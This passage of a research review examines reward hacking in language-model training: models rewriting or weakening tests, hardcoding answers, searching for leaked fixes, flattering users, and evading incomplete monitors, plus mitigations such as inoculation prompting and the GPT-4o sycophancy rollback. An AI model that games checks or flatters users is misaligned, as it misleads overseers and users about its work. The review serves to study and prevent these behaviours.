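| Llama 3.2 3B | Open | 78.9% | 1.9% |
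| Llama 3.2 3B | Closed | 1.9% | 6.8% |

This is strong evidence that opportunity alone does not explain the behavior. All four models had the same chance to rewrite the tests, but only those that could earn reward by doing so in training did it often. The result is also evidence that earlier exposure alone does not explain the behavior in these two models, which Wu and Tang chose partly because they predate the routine use of reinforcement learning with automatic graders.

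In the open condition, however, the models rewrote the test function in a large share of attempts from the first step, before any reward could have taught them to. Most of these early rewrites failed because they contained real checks that the model's own solution did not pass. This looks more like a programmer's habit of supplying tests with code than like cheating. The models mostly dropped the habit after about 10 steps, then resumed it after about 25, now with tests that passed whatever the solution did. Reward seems to have turned a harmless habit into gaming, which fits the idea that training amplifies what a model already does.

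Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, closed an exploit in a different way. Their tasks describe a set of trains and ask for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". If the grader checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train, a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter grader renames every train before applying the model's answer, so a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails.

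The researchers trained two copies of the same base model using OLMo 3's reinforcement learning recipe, changing only the grader. In the model trained with the lazy grader, a gap between the two graders' scores appeared partway through training and kept growing. In the model trained with the strict grader, the gap stayed near zero. That model could still have listed the trains, but its scores from the lazy grader would have revealed this, so the strict grader didn't hide the behaviour it was meant to prevent. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one model per grader.

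The same method can test sycophancy if the exploitable flaw is that the grader rewards agreement. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built three environments for Qwen3-4B. In one, similar to Wu and Tang's, the model can overwrite the tests for its code. In another, it writes short biographies and can raise its score by inventing facts. The third is a medical chat in which each patient suggests a diagnosis, and half of these suggestions are right. An answer that matches a physician's earns 1 point, while a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5.

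Qwen3-4B was already somewhat sycophantic before this training. The best monitors in the study reduced sycophancy by 22 to 23 percentage points from the model trained with the half-point for agreement, to the level of a model trained without it. The flawed reward therefore caused roughly that much of the sycophancy. Sycophancy and specification gaming are the same behaviour here, and the usual patch for gaming reduces it. But the researchers built the bias into the grader, so the result shows what such a grader can do but not how often real graders have this flaw.

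### Closing it midway

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three separate exploits. They call a solution gamed if it passes at least 80% of these tests and at most 10% of a complete set. Sustained gaming, defined as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164. At about step 180, when the rate was 40%, they copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling it about the change.

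Three of the copies were each trained with two of the three exploits closed and one left open. After 60 steps, they used the open exploit in 49%, 54% and 61% of their solutions, and it accounted for 85–91% of each copy's gaming. Closing two exploits didn't reduce gaming at all, and the model had evidently not just memorised one trick.

The researchers switched another copy to a correct reward based on the complete tests. Its gaming fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When they restored the original reward after 80 steps, gaming reached the 25% threshold again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The correct reward seems to have suppressed the tendency to game without removing it.

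But the comparison with 164 steps exaggerates the effect. The restored run started with a model that still gamed 3% of the time, and reward acts faster on a behaviour that a model already shows. A fairer comparison is with moments in the original training when gaming was similarly rare. Beigi and colleagues report those figures for another purpose. They showed each checkpoint a fixed set of gamed solutions and counted how often it recognised that the solution was wrong, predicted that the tests would accept it and explained why. Among checkpoints that gamed less than 5% of the time, those with a high score on this measure averaged a gaming rate of 37% 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score.

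The copy trained on the correct reward kept its high score of about 0.73 and returned to gaming about as fast as the high-scoring checkpoints had first learned it. So the correct reward left the model roughly where it had been just before gaming began to rise quickly, rather than returning it to its original state.

By contrast, rewarding solutions at random reduced gaming to 4–7% and lowered the score from 0.74 towards its early level of about 0.15. The researchers conclude that any coherent reward preserves the model's understanding of the tests, while an incoherent one lets it decay. But random rewards might also have made the model worse at explaining code in general, which would lower the score even if the model forgot nothing about exploits.

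The switch to a correct reward also combined two changes, closing the three exploits and replacing an incomplete set of tests with a complete one. In another copy, the researchers blocked the exploits but kept the incomplete tests. The score again stayed at 0.73, so complete tests were not needed to preserve it.

Patching one loophole after another can go on for a long time. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* ran 32 simulations based on real regulations and added a new rule after each successful strategy. The trained model found 61% of the loopholes that legislators or regulators had later closed, while an untrained copy that saw its own growing list of rules found 43%. So the model can find many of these loopholes without training, but it finds more with it. These rules are only text, and a sealed computer system may be much harder to get around.

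### Closing it only at test

The models that Wu and Tang trained with the exploit did not do the task properly when it was closed. Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2% for the copy trained without the exploit. If the models had gamed only because the exploit was open, they should have done the task properly once it was closed.

It still had most of its ability to program. On HumanEval and MBPP, two other sets of programming problems, it scored 57% and 48%, compared with 68% and 52% for the other copy. On LeetCode, it may have kept writing useless tests in a format it associated with gaming.

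Some of the loss in honest ability probably comes from a lack of practice. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the number puzzle from Khalifa and colleagues. When every prompt allowed gaming, ordinary reinforcement learning left honest ability far below the starting model's. When they blocked gaming on half of the prompts and told the model so in those prompts, the same training improved honest ability about as much as any of the methods designed to prevent gaming. A model can evidently learn to solve puzzles on some prompts while it learns to game others.

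The leaked solutions that Gui studied are a less controlled case. Coding agents often work on a copy of a software project from before a bug was fixed, and the copy may contain later history that includes the fix. Gui gave nine models 20 repair tasks from three large projects, with three runs per task. He used only cleaned environments and did not train any models, so the study does not compare leaky environments with cleaned ones.

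Eight of the models searched for a solution anyway, on 18 of the 20 tasks. They usually began with an honest attempt and started searching after it stalled. On the two tasks where none of them searched, the reward varied little between attempts, which Gui takes as a sign that the tasks were easy. The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, inspected the system's installed packages on one task. Gui considers this ordinary engineering, because the task was to fix a build failure.

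The models can't have searched because searching worked, since there was nothing to find. But a model can't know that an exploit is closed until it checks, so a capable agent that has run out of ideas might search without having learned to cheat. Gui gave every model the same tools and instructions, so the differences between them are better evidence that training had an effect. His view that they learned the shortcut in leaky training environments is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. To test it, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on repositories with the later history and another on the same repositories without it, then give both the cleaned tasks.

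Gui cites a report by Cursor, a company that makes coding software, that compared a frontier model's scores with and without access to the history and the web. The model had copied most of its successful fixes, and its score fell substantially without that access. The experiment measures how much of the score came from leaks but doesn't explain why the model looked for them.

### Removing the tendency and leaving the exploit open

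Closing an exploit at test removes the opportunity and leaves the tendency. Ward and colleagues did the reverse in the number puzzle, using Qwen3-8B:

1. They first trained the model on examples that included some gaming, after which it gamed 4.7% of puzzles. They then froze its weights and added two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to delete later.
2. During reinforcement learning, a simple monitor flagged the most obvious kind of gaming, in which the model replaces the test with one that always passes. It missed every other kind.
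3. Flagged attempts changed only the neurons marked for deletion. Other attempts changed both sets.
4. Between these updates, the neurons to be kept also trained alone on ordinary programming problems that offered no exploit.
5. After training, the researchers deleted the second set.

Before the deletion, the model gamed up to 38% of puzzles in the obvious way. Afterwards, it gamed 1.6% by any method, although every exploit was still open. On a version of the puzzle where gaming is impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. The researchers used this version only to test ability, not to train a comparison model.

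In a control, every attempt updated both sets of neurons, and the model still gamed about 22% of puzzles after one set was deleted. The result therefore depends on sorting the updates, not on deletion alone.

An open exploit is not enough to cause gaming in this model. The experiment also shows that training can keep gaming and honest skill in separate parts of a network, but the method was designed to separate them, so the result doesn't show that they are separate in an ordinary model. It also doesn't show how gaming first arises, since the initial examples had already taught the model some gaming.

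Beigi and colleagues found a weaker effect in a model they had not trained in this way. Removing the activation directions associated with understanding the gap between the tests and the task lowered gaming by 26 points and barely changed the model's coding accuracy on a separate measure. But the model also produced more ordinary failures and fewer partly correct solutions that satisfied the tests, so the directions were not specific to gaming.

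### Do models game what they cannot solve?

Gui observed the searching mostly on harder tasks. Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels of their puzzles and 458 on the ten harder ones. These are correlations in models that had already been trained, and harder tasks also differ in other ways, such as how long attempts take.

Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training problems while keeping the exploit and the reward the same. They made three equal-sized sets of programming problems, of which Qwen3-4B could initially solve 20%, 38% and 49%, and trained it ten times on each. Gaming took over in all ten runs on the hardest set and in six on the easiest. When runs with a monitor are included, gaming also started about 70 steps later on the easiest set than on the hardest. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set changed little, so the easier problems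 did more than delay gaming.

With ten runs per set, a difference of ten to six in this direction would occur about 4% of the time if difficulty had no effect. The definition of gaming also makes runs on the easier set slightly less likely to count, because gamed answers must outnumber correct ones and the easier set produces more correct answers. The difference in timing is statistically much stronger.

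GRPO's formula may explain why easier problems help. Suppose that one of 16 attempts at a problem games the tests and three others solve it honestly. Ignoring partial credit for compiling, each of the four successful attempts has an advantage of 1.73. If seven others solve it honestly, each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.00. GRPO therefore reinforces the gamed attempt less on the easier problem, while giving equal reinforcement to seven honest solutions instead of three.

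On this account, gaming depends on how much reward honest work earns, and difficulty matters because it reduces that reward. Wu and Tang separated the effects of difficulty and reward. They first switched to easier problems, which stopped Phi-4-mini from returning to gaming, although Llama still did. They then kept the easier problems but limited how many correct solutions could influence each update of 256 attempts. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models started gaming sooner. The problems were no harder, so the scarcity of honest reward must have been responsible.

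Difficulty explains the start of gaming better than its final extent. Phi-4-mini ended up gaming 99.9% of problems, while the copy trained without the exploit could solve 15.2% of them. The gaming model may have started because it couldn't get enough reward from correct solutions, but by the end it must also have gamed nearly all of the problems that the copy could solve.

The medical chat is a similar case. Wong and colleagues call sycophancy suboptimal there because a correct diagnosis earns more than agreement with a wrong one, but always agreeing still scores higher for any model that is right less than about 75% of the time. Always agreeing earns 1 point when the patient is right and 0.5 when the patient is wrong, an average of 0.75, while ignoring the patient earns roughly the model's own accuracy. Without the half-point for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis, always agreeing would still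 average 0.5, so the patch lowers the threshold to about 50% but leaves some incentive for a weak model to defer.

### What else a patch changes

A patch usually removes both the opportunity to game and the reward for gaming. When Wu and Tang denied a model access to the tests, it could neither discover the exploit nor be rewarded for using it. The stricter grader in the train puzzles removed only the reward, which was enough to prevent gaming. The opposite experiment would let a model game successfully during training but exclude those attempts from the updates.

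Patching an exploit can also make the task harder. Phi-4-mini earned full marks on nearly every problem with the exploit open but on few with it closed, so the two copies differed in both the amount and the kind of successful behaviour that training could reinforce. Deleting a software repository's entire history would remove information that honest engineers use, but Gui removed only the later part.

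Unknown exploits may remain. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its environments before training and still made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run, though not all of them were for exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* used a search agent that found many exploits its cleanup had missed. Automatic repairs may also fail. Rajan checked seven gameable tasks that a language model had judged to be repaired and found that only one had been.

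An incomplete patch can make a model look honest. In one comparison run, Ward and colleagues penalised every attempt that their monitor flagged. The model stopped replacing the tests with ones that always pass, but it learned to delete one of the test's requirements instead, and did so in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on that monitor would have concluded that the model had stopped gaming the tests.

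A complete patch makes successful gaming impossible in the patched environment, so a score of zero there doesn't show whether a model has lost the tendency to game or only the opportunity. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes control models trained in a fully patched copy of an environment. Such models need to be tested in an environment where gaming is possible before anyone can conclude that they don't game.

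The solution is to test every model in an environment that it did not train on and that still has an open exploit. Ward and colleagues adapted two sets of programming problems for this purpose, with files and instructions similar to those of the number puzzle. Adding up the types of gaming they counted gives these rates:

| Training | Gaming on HumanEval | Gaming on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4% | 11.5% |
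| Number puzzle with open exploits | 29.2% | 62.9% |
| Sealed programming problems only | 0.7% | 8.8% |
| Sorted updates, before deleting neurons | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| Sorted updates, after deleting neurons | 1.2% | 9.9% |

Training on the gameable puzzle made the model much more likely to game tasks it had not seen, while training on sealed problems did not. The model also learned more than one trick. Much of the new gaming on LeetCode consisted of writing the expected answers into the solution, which the puzzle did not allow, although the starting model already did this occasionally.

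The comparison between open and sealed training is imperfect because the two models practised different tasks. The model trained on sealed problems practised LeetCode and solved more of the LeetCode test problems, so it had less need to game them. A sealed version of the number puzzle would have been a better control.

The tendency also did not transfer to every environment. The researchers tested the model with sorted updates, before deleting any neurons, on five more prompts that looked less like the puzzle. In one, where the model could see the tests but not edit them, it wrote in the expected answers 41% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model. In the other four, its gaming stayed within about 2 points of the starting model's. A developer using only those four would have missed a tendency that showed up in the others, so a patched model needs testing in several open environments,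 including some that closely resemble its training.

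## Leaving the exploit open and changing instructions or earlier examples

Researchers can leave the environment, its exploit and the reward unchanged, and change either the instructions the model gets during training or the text it trained on beforehand. If two such runs have different results, the exploit and the reward can't explain the difference by themselves, because both runs had them.

A weakness of this design is that changing the prompt changes what the model tries, so a prompt that mentions an exploit can raise the reward the model collects even though the reward rule stays the same.

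### Gaming examples before reinforcement learning

The number puzzle from Khalifa and colleagues gives the cleanest test of earlier examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways, always with the same exploit and the same reward:

| Before reinforcement learning | Gaming after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No extra training | Did not emerge |
| SFT on 15,599 examples, about 190 of them gamed | 96% |
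| SFT on the same examples without the gamed ones | Near zero |

Deleting 1.2% of the examples barely changes the amount of training, so the drop in gaming must have come from removing the gamed examples. In this model, those examples were necessary for gaming, and together with the exploit and the reward they were sufficient. The model trained on clean examples also solved about 78% of the puzzles legitimately, the highest rate of any condition.

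Such a small number of examples can matter because, as with sycophancy, a reward amplifies only what the model already does. Each update used 256 attempts, so a model that gamed 1% of the time would produce two or three gamed attempts per update, while one that gamed once in 100,000 attempts would produce one about every 390 updates.

However, models can also learn to game without gamed examples. Two models did so without any SFT, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reached about 60%. Gamed examples also don't always lead to gaming, since Llama 3.1 8B saw the same examples and did not game.

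For three smaller models, the researchers also varied the share of clean examples they replaced with gamed ones in a set of 2,000. Llama 3.2 3B ended at around 80% with shares of 5%, 10% and 20%, and a larger share only made it start sooner. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the smallest share and roughly 45–52% with the larger ones. These figures are below the 60% it reached without SFT, so the clean examples may have lowered its rate. A run with no gamed examples would have tested this.

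Earlier examples may also teach a particular technique. The seeded 7B model nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done in the examples, while the unseeded 3B model changed the target number. The two models differ in size as well as training, so this comparison is only suggestive. The 7B model also learned more than this one technique. On HumanEval, gamed solutions rose from 3% to 38% of those that passed the visible tests, and models there mostly hardcoded the expected answers.

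Text that describes an exploit can also prepare a model to game. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on synthetic documents about how a testing environment works. After clean instruction tuning, the models went through reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with an exploitable grader and a prompt that did not mention gaming. All four learned to game, most often by ending the test run early with a success signal or by changing how the test software reported failures. Agents that had the same reinforcement learning without the documents passed almost no gaming on to other agents, which suggests they had learned little gaming themselves.

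### Forbidding the exploit

If models game because they think it is allowed, forbidding it should stop them. Hu and colleagues described the three exploits in the system prompt and varied the framing in five steps, from requesting their use to prohibiting it. Prohibition delayed and reduced gaming during reinforcement learning but did not prevent it.

Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because one of the models could still identify the techniques as reward hacks when asked, even though it presented its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. But prohibition may work better in other settings. In this experiment, the prohibiting prompts also explained how the exploits worked, and the models solved almost none of the problems honestly, so gaming was nearly their only source of reward.

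In the number puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues gave the seeded 7B model one of two warnings not to modify the tests, and gaming stayed below 20% with either. Honest success was about 40% with the milder warning and zero with the stricter one. Gaming counts only when the tests pass, so a model that never passes them will appear not to game. The low gaming rate under the stricter warning is therefore poor evidence that the model learned to follow it.

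Forbidding gaming can also fail in models that have finished training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that five models, tested on Wordle and two sliding or stacking puzzles, sometimes gamed the task even when the prompt explicitly forbade it. Like other tests that change only the prompt, this one doesn't show where in training the behaviour came from.

### Requesting the unwanted behaviour during training

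Inoculation prompting does the opposite of prohibition. It has four steps:

1. Start with training data or an environment in which the model will learn an unwanted behaviour.
2. Add an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits that behaviour.
3. Train as usual, without correcting the responses or the reward.
4. Remove the instruction and test the model with ordinary prompts.

The method rests on a hypothesis about why narrow training has broad effects. A model trained on gamed answers to ordinary requests has to become more likely to game in general in order to predict them. If the requests ask for gaming, a model that follows instructions already assigns those answers a high probability, so it has little left to learn.

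A small invented model makes this more precise. Let g be the log-odds of gaming under the ordinary prompt, and let c be the amount the training prompt adds to g. The loss on a gamed example is ln(1 + e^(−(g + c))). Its slope with respect to either g or c is −(1 − p), where p is the current chance of gaming under the training prompt. Each update therefore raises g and c by equal amounts, and the updates shrink as p approaches 1. Suppose that before training the model games 1% of the time under the ordinary prompt, and that training stops when it games 95% of the time under the training prompt.

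| Training prompt | Gaming under that prompt before training | Gaming under the ordinary prompt after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 95% |
| Ordinary plus an irrelevant instruction | 1% | 30% |
| Request that works half the time | 50% | 4% |
| Request that works nine times in ten | 90% | 1.4% |

The second row shows that any fixed instruction used in training can reduce how much the behaviour carries over to prompts without that instruction, because the model may associate the behaviour with whatever accompanied it. An inoculation experiment therefore needs a control with an irrelevant instruction.

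Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title, and both included this control. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programming answers that worked only for the one visible test. Adding a request for such code to the training prompts reduced gaming under the ordinary prompt and increased correct solutions. With two of the four requests they tried, the model solved more problems than before training, even though every training example was gamed. Instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" were much less effective.

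Their sycophancy experiment used Gemma 2B Instruct and questions about greatest common divisors. In the training examples, a user proposed an answer, and the assistant praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked through the solution. The user was always right, so the examples could not teach the model when to disagree, and after training it often confirmed wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit, which suggests the method is sensitive to wording. Adding requests for praise to the training prompts reduced the praise in the model's answers but had little effect on its agreement with wrong answers. Flattery and agreement can therefore respond to different interventions even when the model learns both from the same examples.

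The hypothesis predicts that requests which already elicit the behaviour before training should inoculate best. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between elicitation and inoculation of 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons, with 0.57 for sycophancy. Qwen 2 is an exception. None of the requests made it game the task before training, yet they inoculated it better than irrelevant instructions did. There are two possible explanations that the simple hypothesis doesn't include. The requests might have made gaming more likely without producing it in the sampled answers, or the model might have learned to follow them during training.

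In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis more directly by changing what a prompt meant to the model. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when its prompt was "You are Bob." They then trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters under the same prompt. The model learned to use capitals but not Spanish, about as it would have if the prompt had explicitly asked for Spanish. Without the first stage, the prompt did not have this effect. A parallel experiment with "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

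Their experiment on gaming did not reduce gaming. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on gamed answers to harmless tasks also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a side effect called emergent misalignment. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the malicious answers, but the model still gamed tasks when the prompt was absent. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt described malice and not gaming.

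### The same comparison in reinforcement learning

These results come from SFT, where the responses are fixed. In reinforcement learning, a prompt that permits gaming also makes gaming more common during training. Khalifa and colleagues added a passage to the puzzle prompt describing how to make the test pass by overriding it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both already seeded by SFT, gamed nearly 100% of the time with the passage and hardly at all once the researchers removed it. Honest success fell early in training and only partly recovered.

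Without the passage, the same seeded 7B model had reached 96% under the same reward. Frequent, well-rewarded gaming in training is therefore not enough to make a model game under ordinary instructions. The comparison didn't include an irrelevant instruction of similar length, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the passage's content. The method also doesn't always work this well in reinforcement learning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that another study by Wong, Engels and Nanda found only partial protection against gaming.

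In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic compared prompts in the company's production reinforcement learning, again with the reward unchanged, and measured how far gaming spread into other misconduct. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt presenting gaming as acceptable reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. The model saw this prompt both when it wrote its attempts and when training updated its weights, but not in the tests. MacDiarmid's team also tried inserting a permissive prompt into finished transcripts and using these for supervised fine-tuning, which did not prevent the misalignment. The effect therefore can't depend only on the wording of the permission.

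*Shallow Beliefs* describes an independent replication that trained Llama 3.3 70B five times with each prompt. The 103 programming problems had deliberately wrong tests, and every prompt hinted at the exploits. Models that learned to game did so about 100% of the time and scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misalignment. When the prompt added that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that gamed scored about the same as models that had never learned to. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in another replication.

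Putting the permission into earlier training did not work. The researchers trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model endorsed this view, even in debate. But in reinforcement learning it began gaming sooner than the original model, and its misalignment scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55. All four of these runs scored higher than all five runs without the documents. A model's stated view of gaming is evidently a poor predictor of what it will learn when training rewards gaming.

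In both experiments, the outcome that changed was broad misalignment. The experiments are good evidence that instructions affect what else a model learns from gaming, but not that permission to game prevents the gaming itself from carrying over to ordinary prompts.

Recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the two jobs that a prompt does in reinforcement learning.

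| Method | Prompt when the model writes its attempts | Prompt when training updates the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Inoculation prompting | Permits gaming | Permits gaming |
| Recontextualisation | Discourages gaming | Permits gaming |

The discouraging prompt keeps gamed attempts rare. Training presents any that still occur as responses to a prompt that allowed them, so they should do less to raise gaming in general. Tan and colleagues cite the work as evidence that the approach can reduce specification gaming in reinforcement learning. Because the approach both discourages gaming when attempts are generated and permits it during training, identifying the cause of the benefit requires another run that uses the discouraging prompt at both stages. If the model gamed just as little in that run, the benefit would come from the rarer attempts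 and not from the permission.

### Absent, or waiting for a cue?

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that their inoculated models' gaming depends on the prompt and is not deeply internalised. But a low rate of gaming at test could mean either that reinforcement learning taught no new tendency to game or that it taught one that appears only with a cue. The first would be better evidence that permission to game stops a general habit from forming.

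A high rate of gaming when the training prompt is restored doesn't show that training taught the model to game, because an obedient model games when asked even if it has never trained on gaming. In the invented model, every version games 95% of the time under its training prompt, so the useful measure is how much that rate rose during training. A rise from 90% to 95% leaves little room for a new tendency, whereas a rise from 1% to 95% means that the model learned a tendency tied to the prompt.

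Wichers and colleagues restored the request but compared the inoculated models mainly with models trained on the same data without the request. Most inoculated models showed no significant increase in compliance, though Qwen 2.5 7B gamed more when asked. Africa and Holmes repeated the programming and sycophancy tasks on models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and also measured how the original models responded to the request or close variants of it, which provides the missing baseline. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the unwanted behaviour.

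| Behaviour and model | No request, ordinary training | No request, inoculated | Request, before training | Request, inoculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible test, Qwen3.6 | 96.3 | 4.9 | 31.5 | 75.6 |
| Fitting code to the visible test, Gemma 4 | 98.5 | 5.3 | 96.9 | 80.1 |
| Fitting code to the visible test, OLMo 3.1 | 87.1 | 5.7 | 40.1 | 80.9 |
| Confirming a wrong answer, Qwen3.6 | 29.8 | 17.7 | 51 | 50.3 |
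| Confirming a wrong answer, OLMo 3.1 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 19 | 32.9 |

On the programming task, Qwen and OLMo gamed about twice as often on request after inoculated training as before it. They had learned to game more, but the added gaming was confined to prompts that requested it. Gemma already gamed almost every time when asked, so its rate had little room to rise. For sycophancy, inoculation helped Qwen moderately without making it more sycophantic on request, while OLMo became more sycophantic on request and no less sycophantic without a request. The drop in the second column isn't due to the request alone, because the training data also included correct responses to prompts without the request, which directly taught the models to behave well on such prompts.

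A second test uses prompts that resemble the training prompt without asking for the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that taught it to adopt Hitler's persona when a question used a particular format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." With no system prompt, the persona largely disappeared in nine of ten runs. With the inoculation prompt, it returned almost every time, compared with 31% in models trained without inoculation. It also appeared at substantial rates under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which obedience can't explain. The rates varied widely between runs, and far fewer prompts triggered the persona when training used a different inoculation prompt.

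Such stray triggers may be rarer when a model learns from its own responses. In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that requested them. When it trained on its own answers, the exact training prompt produced misaligned responses to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, and prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning produced none. When it trained on another model's answers, the rate under the exact prompt rose to 21.6%. Including reasoning in the training data also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the exact prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% without it. The models in the number puzzle learned from their own reasoned attempts, so they may have few stray triggers, but Khalifa and colleagues tested them only with the exact passage and without it.

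A third test is to remove the cue altogether. Africa and Holmes replaced the English request with a new token that users can't type, then deleted the token after training on bad advice. Ordinary prompts rarely brought the bad advice back, but restoring the token did, so the tendency was still in the weights and deletion had only cut off access to it. A learned token doesn't always confine a behaviour this well. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which introduced a token at an earlier stage of training, English synonyms and negated versions of the prompt often still triggered the misconduct.

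For the number puzzle, the most useful further test would be to continue reinforcement learning under the ordinary prompt, with the exploit still open. The inoculated model should be compared with the seeded model from before reinforcement learning, because SFT had already trained both on gamed answers to ordinary prompts. If gaming returned much faster in the inoculated model, the earlier reward had a lasting effect. If both took equally long, the permission would have kept nearly all of the rewarded gaming from becoming a general habit.

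## Rollbacks and repairs in production systems

A developer whose released model flatters users has to stop the flattery quickly, and has little reason to keep training a faulty version for comparison. Developers' reports are therefore more like case studies than controlled experiments. They cover real systems at full scale, but developers usually apply several fixes at once and rarely have a comparison model without them.

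### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT, making it clearly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

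OpenAI usually tests many small post-training changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

None of the checks before launch stopped the update. Results from the offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality were generally good, but none of the offline tests required for launch tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it.

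That A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. A model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would have scored well on both the test and the reward.

### Did the new reward weaken an old one?

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. Three days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had more simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The earlier statement also mentioned adjustments to the model's default personality, which the later account does not name.

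The later explanation contains two mechanisms, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing response, and the starting model agrees with 30% of mistaken claims. Training on this reward alone lowers the agreement rate to 14%, by the amplification formula with β = 1. Now suppose a second reward takes over a third of the total weight.

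| Second reward's preference for agreement | Combined preference for agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 | 18% |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 21% |
| 2 | 0 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 37% |

In the first row, the second reward doesn't depend on agreement, but adding it still leaves agreement higher than the primary reward alone would, because the primary reward now has less weight. At most, this dilution cancels the primary reward's restraint on agreement, which would leave the model at its starting rate of 30%. A higher rate requires a reward that favours agreement. OpenAI could therefore compare the updated GPT-4o with the checkpoint from which its reinforcement learning began. If the updated model was more sycophantic, dilution can't be the whole explanation.

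OpenAI's claim that the primary reward limited sycophancy is plausible, since the reward model behind Claude 2 reduced two of three kinds of sycophancy when Sharma and colleagues used it to select responses. But OpenAI's account includes no measurements of what the primary reward favoured, how much weight it lost or how strongly users' ratings favoured agreement. Scoring matched pairs of agreeing and correcting responses with each reward would provide much of this information without any training. Replacing the thumbs reward with an unrelated one of equal weight would then help show whether sycophancy increased because the primary reward was diluted or because the thumbs reward favoured agreement.

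OpenAI later did something similar for a harmless verbal habit, its models' frequent mentions of goblins. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that the company compared training responses with and without such words and found that one reward signal, used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, scored responses containing them higher. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which makes mentions nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

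Knowing which reward was involved did not make the habit easy to remove. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the company retired the personality. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which had never had the personality but whose SFT data contained many examples of the words. OpenAI then removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, so a later decline would not show which step had worked.

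### Dividing the effect among the changes

The GPT-4o rollback is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the rise in sycophancy. OpenAI restored the old model within days, to mostly the same users, so a change in what people asked is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is unknown because OpenAI published no rate of sycophancy for either version. OpenAI says a new system prompt mitigated much of the harm, but this remedy is little evidence about the cause.

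The rollback doesn't show how much each change contributed to the effect. The next table, also invented, gives three different reasons for a rise in sycophancy from 10% to 40% with the full update.

| Changes in the model | Feedback reward alone responsible | All three needed for most of the rise | Feedback or memory sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old model) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Feedback reward only | 40% | 13% | 38% |
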